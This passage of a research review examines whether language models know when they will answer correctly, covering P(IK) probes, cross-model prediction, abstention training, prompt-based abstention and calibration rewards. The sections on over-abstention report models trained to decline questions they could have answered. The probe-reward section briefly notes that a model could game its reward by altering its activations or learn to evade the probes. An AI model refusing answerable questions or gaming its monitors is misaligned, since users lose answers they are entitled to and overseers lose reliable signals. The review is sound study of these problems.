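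On trivia questions held back from training, the 52B model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested the trivia-trained version on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
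|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Some of the ability to rank questions carried over to new tasks, but calibration mostly did not. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, so a system that declined to answer when its score fell below a fixed threshold would have refused many questions it could answer. Training on more tasks also improved the ranking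 on GSM8K, but the scores there went from mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, even though the training questions came without any. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find. On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution. Solutions that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and solutions to a different problem lowered it.

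These results rule out the simplest shortcut, giving every question on a topic the same confidence, because the article changes the score without changing the topic. But a score based only on a question's general difficulty would also have risen, because an article that contains the answer makes the question easier for any reader.

### General difficulty or self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) may reflect only how difficult a question is in general. Whether it does is hard to settle because language models tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

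An intermediate possibility is that the head learns from its training labels that the model is, for example, unusually good at geography and bad at football. The head's scores would then fit this model better than any other, but anyone with the same labels could learn the same pattern without access to the model's internal states.

To test the doubt, the researchers used two 12B models with the same architecture but different training text. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned P(IK) from its own trivia results. They compared the models on the test questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

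| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it got right than to those that only the other got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the higher average to the same group, so the result is evidence against that explanation. But the effect is small, and each model still gave an average of about 41% to the questions that only the other got right. The test also doesn't separate self-knowledge from a learned list of strengths and weaknesses, because each model was trained on its own results.

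A further experiment removed that difference by training both models on A's results and, separately, both on B's. From the same labels, both can learn which kinds of question the labelled model tends to answer correctly. If a model still predicted its own results better than the other model did, the advantage would have to come from something else in the model, such as its internal states.

A head trained from A predicted A with an AUROC of 0.8633, and one trained from B did so with 0.8631. The head trained from B predicted B with 0.8717, and the one trained from A did so with 0.8460. Kadavath and colleagues call these results "mixed but encouraging". B may have some access to what it knows while A has none. The numbers fit equally well if each model is 1.3 points better at predicting itself and B is also 1.3 points better at predicting in general. The two effects would cancel when the target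 is A and add up to 2.6 points when it is B. Results from only two models, with no margins of error, aren't enough to choose between these explanations, and a difference this small could also be chance.

### Whether another model predicts just as well

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison with models from different developers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, they trained open models to judge whether a given answer was correct, which is closer to P(True) than to P(IK). Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to work better than simply asking the model. But Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were correct. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that such estimates are probably not specific to the model that makes them.

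Mistral might have won only because it knew more of the answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison in both directions with two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the predictor saw the answer, Qwen correctly classified 84.4% of Llama's answers as right or wrong, while Llama correctly classified only 80.7% of its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When they hid the answer, which made the task a version of P(IK), Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families.

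Differences in general strength could still hide a small advantage, as they may have with A and B. Averaging over both directions removes these differences. The table shows the mean AUROC of two models predicting themselves minus the mean AUROC of the same two predicting each other. The results for models A and B come from Kadavath and colleagues, and the others from Xiao and colleagues.

| Pair of models | Predictor sees the answer? | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Difference |
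|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (12B) | No | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | No | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | No | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |

When the predictor doesn't see the answer, the difference is positive for all four pairs but never much above one point. Xiao and colleagues tested on about 3,500 questions, so each AUROC is uncertain by a point or two and none of their rows is convincing alone. When the predictor sees the answer, the models do worse on themselves than on each other. A likely reason is that a model still finds its own mistake plausible when it looks again, whereas another model is more likely to notice it. Kadavath and colleagues also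 observed that models tend to find their own answers more plausible.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including itself. It predicted whether its own answers were right with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on its own answers. Other models' answers would hardly help this much if the skill depended mainly on introspection.

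Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such averages can conceal real self-knowledge. Pairs of models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose Llama's states contain a signal about its own success that only Llama has. Because Qwen usually succeeds where Llama does, a probe can use that signal to predict Qwen's success, so Qwen's own states seem to add no information.

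The researchers trained linear probes on models' internal states at the end of each question, leaving the models themselves unchanged. Each probe predicted whether one of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B) would answer correctly, using either that model's own states or another's. On the full test sets, only Gemma's own states gave an advantage over another model's, and only on factual questions. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, and each model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage remained statistically significant in seven of the nine after they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another source of states. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

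The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because much of a mathematics problem's difficulty is visible in its text, while success on an obscure fact depends on whether this particular model stored it. The advantage also appeared at the depth where one would expect a signal from memory retrieval. It was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and kept growing in later layers.

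But the advantage is small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, when Qwen3-32B is among the rivals. The "~5%" in the paper's summary is this gain as a share of the gap between the best rival probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the best rival probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation puts the three models' own probes between 0.50 and 0.57 across the factual datasets, which is little better than chance on the questions where self-knowledge matters most. The selection of questions also puts the rival probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it picks up about whether the other model will succeed is misleading whenever the two models disagree. The true benefit of using a model's own states may therefore be smaller than the measured advantage.

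The evidence is consistent with P(IK) mostly reflecting how hard a question is for language models in general, with a small contribution from the model's own internal states on factual questions. General difficulty may be enough for deciding when to decline, but it does not by itself support the tracking explanation, because a model's apparent reports on its own knowledge could mostly reflect the question's difficulty.

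### How much the question alone gives away

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether predictors rely mainly on the question by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. The predictor could then learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as a probe on the model's frozen states, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, also did about as well as the frozen probe.

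However, patterns in a question's wording may not carry over to new topics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their question-only probe with classifiers given OpenAI's embedding of the question. After training on trivia, the best embedding classifier slightly outperformed the probe on further trivia. On new factual datasets, the probe outperformed every alternative, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on questions about the birth years of notable people. None of the methods predicted success on GSM8K well. A language model's states therefore contain information about success that transfers better to new factual topics than an embedding of the question does. This comparison doesn't show that the states must be the model's own, because an embedding is a weaker rival than another language model's states.

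A question's general difficulty can also be measured by how hard people find it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained one set of linear probes to predict these scores from a model's internal states before it answered, and another to predict the model's own success rate. The probes for human difficulty did better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Part of this gap may be because the success rates were noisier, since the researchers estimated each one from only five attempts for the largest model.

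Even so, the success probes predicted that model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so the states contain information about what is hard for the model as distinct from what is hard for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether another model's states would predict those failures equally well, but Ashuach and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest they might.

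Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons in writing before it answers. From the low to the high setting, its accuracy on a group of mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could not extract. But when a model works out its answer over many steps, its success may depend on something that happens after the question ends. P(IK) is therefore likely to be a less complete guide for reasoning models than for the models of 2022.

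### Trained predictors and the model's own words

These experiments show that researchers can use a model's internal states to train a predictor of whether the model will answer correctly, but they don't show that the model uses the same information when it replies to a user.

The P(IK) head is separate from the outputs that choose the model's next word, so the model can still answer fluently when P(IK) is low. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to state its confidence as text, answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They hoped worked examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the head. Kapoor and colleagues also separated answering from judging the answer, using a different set of weights for each. They name a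 single model that does both as a goal for future work.

Another result from 2022 shows that a model can have useful information without acting on it. The 52B model was well calibrated when it judged single answer options as true or false. But when the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", its accuracy fell sharply and it chose that option too rarely. Including examples in the prompt did not fix the problem.

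*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack, although the evidence concerns the model's behaviour and not whether its answers are correct. The paper compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger.

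Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when some models replied "I don't know" without being prompted to do so, these replies correlated strongly with the probe's score for correctness. The correlation could arise because both the score and the reply depended on how hard the question looked.

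## Experiments that train models to decline questions

Abstention training changes the model's replies, which the separate P(IK) head does not control. Developers train the model on examples where the correct reply is "I don't know", so they need a rule for choosing which questions get that reply. The rule can be based on an answer key, the model's answer probability, or a probe that reads its activations.

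### The common recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out an early form of the recipe. By the time of *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which tested it on models that look up documents, it was in broad use. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
2. Mark its answers, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
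3. Keep the correct answer as the training target where the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce these targets.

The model learns by imitation here. The training does not score its decision to answer or decline, whereas the penalties in the theory section would.

Unlike step 3, the main version of R-Tuning keeps every correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Zhang and colleagues also tested full replacement, with sixteen ways of saying that the answer is unknown. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the full-replacement version.

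### Why a falling error count proves little

A model can make fewer errors simply by answering less. The table compares three policies for the 80/40 model.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Decline half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Decline the harder half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |

Declining half the questions at random halves the errors without identifying which answers are wrong. Accuracy on the attempted questions stays at 60%, which shows that the abstention is not selective. But a model could reach 100% on that measure by answering a single easy question, so the number of correct answers lost by declining also matters.

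Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure both sides by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. They then compute the share of wrong answers that the model held back and the share of right answers that it gave, and combine them:

$$J = P(\text{declined} \mid \text{wrong}) + P(\text{answered} \mid \text{right}) - 1$$

$J$ is 1 for perfect abstention and 0 for random abstention, however many questions the model declines. A model that randomly declines a share $d$ of all questions also declines a share $d$ of those it would get wrong, and it still answers $1-d$ of those it would get right. If a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and declining the harder half removes 30 of its 40 errors and keeps 40 of its 60 right answers, $J$ is $30/40 + 40/60 - 1 \approx 0.42$. Like ECE and AUROC, $J$ does not show whether the model relies on an internal signal or a memorized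 list of topics.

### Sorting by an answer key

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as a person's citizenship or field of work, and separately on MMLU exam questions. They trained on some kinds of fact or exam subject and kept others for testing. The table gives results per 100 questions for the 13B model, calculated from the paper's answer rates and accuracies. The calculation of $J$ uses the original model's answers in place of forced guesses.

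| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | Abstention training: right / wrong / declined | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, kinds of fact seen in training | 66.5 / 33.5 | 38.3 / 5.7 / 56.0 | 0.67 |
| ParaRel, new kinds of fact | 41.8 / 58.2 | 23.0 / 7.2 / 69.8 | 0.46 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43.0 / 57.0 | 24.4 / 18.1 / 57.5 | 0.25 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2 / 48.8 | 32.5 / 15.8 / 51.7 | 0.29 |

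Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, abstention training lost about one right answer for every error it avoided on familiar kinds of fact. On new kinds, it avoided 51 errors and lost 19 right answers, a better ratio only because there were more errors to avoid. Abstention did transfer to new kinds of fact, but the models were clearly worse at choosing which questions to decline. $J$ fell from 0.67 to 0.46, and it roughly halved for the two smaller models.

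The 3B model abstained almost at random on MMLU ($J$ = −0.01). Its errors fell from 79 per 100 questions to fewer than 5, but it declined 94% of the questions. It answered 22.0% of the rest correctly, compared with 21.1% accuracy for a model trained to answer everything.

The R-Tuning models also declined almost every question that has no answer, such as one about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, an invented animal. The replacement versions declined at least 97% of them. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used a fairer benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The training variant that identified the most unanswerable questions also declined most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so it may have become more cautious in general.

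It is also unclear what models learn from the answer-key labels. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and found that its answers usually varied more on the questions the LLaMA models had got wrong. On ParaRel, the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.744 for questions the 13B LLaMA model got wrong and 0.436 for those it got right. The labels therefore partly mark general difficulty, so, as with P(IK), a model trained on them may learn to recognize hard questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

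Meta used a version of the recipe to train Llama 3, a widely distributed model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled several answers. Llama 3 then checked the answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative and wrong, it wrote a refusal to use as the training target. Requiring consistent errors makes it less likely that one unlucky sample will cause a known fact to be labeled as unknown. The paper does not report how many errors this step removed or how many correct answers it replaced with refusals.

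### Over-abstention and its causes

Over-abstention, which many papers call over-refusal, means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that sorting by correctness cut accuracy by more than a third on two sets of factual questions, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

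Zhu and colleagues blame two conflicts in the training data for models declining questions they could answer. The first occurs when questions with nearly identical representations inside the model get opposite targets because the model happened to answer one correctly and not the other. After training, the model may decline both. The second arises because the targets stay fixed while the model changes, so the model can become able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions that it already answered well and with certainty. It improved on 69% of the MMLU questions for which it had initially given the right option a probability below one half.

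The R-Tuning results fit this second explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy on familiar kinds of fact in ParaRel from 41.5% to 66.5%, so the original model's mistakes did not reliably predict what it could answer after training.

The format of the targets may also contribute. Suppose 40% of the questions that look alike to a model have the target "I don't know", while the other 60% have many different names as answers. Each name may then have a probability below 40%. A model that always writes its most probable reply would decline all of these questions, although it might know the answer to most of them.

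To address this, Zhu and colleagues sort questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. For open questions, they measure certainty by how similar ten sampled answers are. They keep the "I don't know" target for questions on which the model is wrong and uncertain, and leave out those on which its answers improve during a trial round of fine-tuning. They report better overall performance than when sorting by correctness alone.

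*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined this method with training to refuse harmful requests. The combination substantially reduced the models' general ability and their correct answers to factual questions when the safety training came first, but preserved both when it came second.

Trained abstention may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half did not. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model may still have had a signal that distinguished these questions, but it no longer acted on it. This result comes from a single training setup, but it shows that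 abstention can fail to transfer even when the questions are of the same kind.

### Sorting by the model's own answer probability

Answer keys are expensive, and sorting questions with one makes the training depend on a grader. Zhang and colleagues had already tried sorting questions without an answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as "unsure". In 8 of 12 comparisons, the resulting models ranked right answers above wrong ones better than models trained on questions sorted with the answer key. However, the training targets still contained the correct answers.

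Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used no answer key. For each training question, the model wrote its most probable answer, and the researchers scored that answer by the average log probability of its tokens.

Questions with the lowest scores get the target "I'm not sure". For the others, the target is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The researchers compute the scores once, before any fine-tuning. The cut-off score between the two groups determines how often the trained model declines.

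The experiments used six open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The development and test sets each had 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. No person or thing appeared in both the development and test sets. A model from a third family, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. Before training, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86.

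For comparison, they trained each model with the same recipe but used an answer key to choose which questions got "I'm not sure". They set the label-free version's cut-off so that it answered about as many questions as the version trained with the answer key. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and assumes that the untrained models answered every question.

| Model | Error rate, untrained | Error rate on attempted questions, labelled | Error rate on attempted questions, label-free | Questions answered, label-free | Errors avoided / right answers lost per 100, label-free |
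|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 63 / 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 55 / 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 38 / 24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 74 / 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 64 / 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 54 / 27 |

Labelled and label-free training both did much better than random abstention, which would have left the error rate on attempted questions unchanged. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any of the six models, but this does not show that the methods are equally good. The labelled models answered about 15% to 50% of questions, and the label-free models 8% to 38%, so the label-free models may have attempted easier questions. The researchers also trained each model only once with each method.

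Both methods made the models decline far too many questions. Qwen3 4B trained without labels kept only about a fifth of the right answers it gave before training. Asaria and colleagues report about seven useful abstentions for each one wasted on a right answer, but their table comparing the method with labelled training implies ratios of between 1.6 and 4. They also report that 39% of all items were answered wrongly, while the table implies 2% to 7%. The 7:1 ratio and the 39% must come from a much milder cut-off than the one used for the table, so the 7:1 ratio does not describe the models in it.

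To check whether the improvement came from learning more facts, the researchers also trained models to answer the low-scoring questions, giving those questions extra weight. The error rate did not change. This check used only 250 questions and a cruder way of marking answers. It rules out memorization but does not show what the model uses to decide when to decline.

The method cannot help with confident errors, because it treats them as answers to keep and trains the model to repeat them. Confident errors made up 36% of all items at the milder cut-off. Meta's procedure instead trains the model to refuse a question when it gives the same wrong answer every time. Using an answer key can thus make a model more reliable while weakening the connection between its replies and its internal signal.

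Label-free training also helps distinguish between the tracking and grader explanations, because no grader decides which questions to decline, so the model cannot be learning where graders catch mistakes. The model could still be declining by topic, and Asaria and colleagues did not check for this by comparing abstentions with the signal within a topic. They also did not test the trained models on a new domain, since all the questions came from the same two collections.

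### Probes as a training signal

A probe can also supply the training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims in long answers, which contained about 64 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, first searched the web and labeled each claim as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in the text and another to predict which were false.

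When the error-detecting probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, then score the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning is these scores multiplied by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they read the activations of the model being trained, that model could raise its reward by changing its activations without improving its text.

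The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of these 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. The retractions and corrections themselves contributed 13, and inserting these repairs as the model wrote its answer contributed the other 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. The total also depends on the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. An untrained Gemma with the same error detector and inserted repairs made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so more than half of the improvement did not require training.

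The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so the 10% improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Inserting the repairs did lower the number to 59.1. It is less clear how many true claims were lost, because about 15% of the full system's flags fell on claims that were not errors, and Prasad and colleagues do not report how many of these the model retracted.

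The probes still worked after training, though the tests were limited. The error-detecting probe was never part of the reward. On the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. Its AUROC before training was 0.94, but that was measured on claims Gemini had already located, so these figures do not show whether training made the probe worse. Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly by using them to choose among 32 repairs, with activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same, but this comparison used a single run after only 360 training steps. They accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

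The probes also judged repairs better than the model's own ratings did. When the researchers asked the original Gemma to rate its repairs from 1 to 10 and used the ratings to choose among 256 of them, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. Some of the information about the repairs in the activations was missing from the ratings. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on Gemini's grades, and a reward based on the probes carries over any mistakes in those grades.

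The evaluation used the same sort of prompts as the training, so it did not test transfer to new domains. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, but these benchmarks measure general ability, not whether the model retracts false claims in an unfamiliar field.

### Changing only the prompt

Zong and colleagues did not change the model's weights. In their I-CALM prompt, they ask the model for a confidence score, state a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and list five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." They compared I-CALM on PopQA with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, and with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM.

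| Model | Method | Questions answered | Errors caught | Right answers kept | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 29% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence threshold | 56% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" prompt | 70% | 47% | 84% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence threshold | 71% | 48% | 85% | 0.33 |
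| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" prompt | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence threshold | 45% | 64% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 69% | 81% | 0.49 |

Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld about 35 wrong answers and 9 right ones per 100 questions. Llama 3 8B declined almost every question when given the simple instruction, but was much more selective under I-CALM. The paper's headline gain of 28.7% in $J$ over the confidence threshold is an average across three models. $J$ fell 8% for GPT-5 mini, rose 16% for Gemini and rose 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from one small model.

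All three parts of the prompt helped GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of questions and $J$ fell to 0.33. Without the confidence score, it answered only 25% and $J$ fell to 0.30. Removing the principles had the smallest effect, lowering $J$ to 0.38.

However, the models did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is more than the 0.4 points for declining only when $p$ is above 70%. A model that applied this rule with accurate probabilities would therefore be right on more than 70% of the questions it attempted. The three models were right on 64%, 68% and 48%. Under the announced payoffs, they earned about 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points per question, less than the 0.40 they would have earned by declining every question.

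More extreme payoffs support the same conclusion. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but the share of errors it caught barely changed, from 48% to 47%. When the reward for abstaining rose to 40 and a right answer still earned 1, the model should never have answered. It caught more errors (78%) but still gave 68% of its right answers. The model seems to abstain more when the reward for abstaining is high, without working out how confident it should be before answering.

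The I-CALM prompt transferred fairly well. Zong and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions that also asked for confidence. One set payoffs only for right and wrong answers, and the other added a reward for abstaining. I-CALM had the highest $J$ in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. All three question sets contain short factual questions with a single answer, so these tests give little evidence about longer tasks or tasks whose answers are harder to check.

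Since a prompt alone can produce selective abstention, an untrained model that answers everything is too weak a baseline for abstention training. Zhang and colleagues told their baseline models that they could decline, but only on the unanswerable questions, where declining was always correct. Asaria and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones and with other fine-tuned versions, but not with the same models under a prompt that rewards abstaining. Their results show that training can turn an internal signal into abstentions, but not how much of that ability the models already had.

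## Experiments that reward accurate stated confidence

Abstention training teaches a model whether to answer, but not how to say how sure it is of the answers it gives. A developer can instead have the model state its confidence in each answer as a number and reward it when that number is accurate. Researchers adopted this approach largely to undo a side effect of training reasoning models with the usual reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

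### Overconfidence after training on correctness alone

OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, described in the theory section, were early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. They don't settle the matter, because GPT-4's post-training relied largely on human ratings and the charts measure answer probabilities rather than stated confidence.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning from other models, so this drop doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 series isolates that effect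 because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention fell at the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between models' replies and their internal states.

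The results for stated confidence are less uniform. The table shows expected calibration error before and after correctness-only training, using figures from Damani and colleagues, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Model | Trained on | ECE on the same kind of task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
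| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
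| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled) | Mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.34 |

On the kind of task used in training, ECE fell in nine of the ten rows, and much of the drop came from higher accuracy. In the first row, accuracy rose from 39.7% before training to 63.0% after. If nearly all of the model's calibration error is overconfidence, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 93% before training and 100% after. The model became more confident, but its accuracy rose more. On the other tasks, its accuracy barely moved, from 53.3% to 53.9%, so the same rise in confidence made ECE worse.

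In the last two rows, however, accuracy also rose on the task the model hadn't trained on, and the same calculation gives no increase in stated confidence. Correctness-only training therefore usually, but not always, makes models more overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

Rewarding only correctness does not discourage overconfidence, because a confident mistake receives the same reward as a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only models never stated a confidence during training, so the researchers obtained one afterwards by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the model's output and letting the model complete it. After training on HotpotQA, nearly all the stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, and their AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

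### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the correctness reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1. Any answer at zero confidence earns 0.

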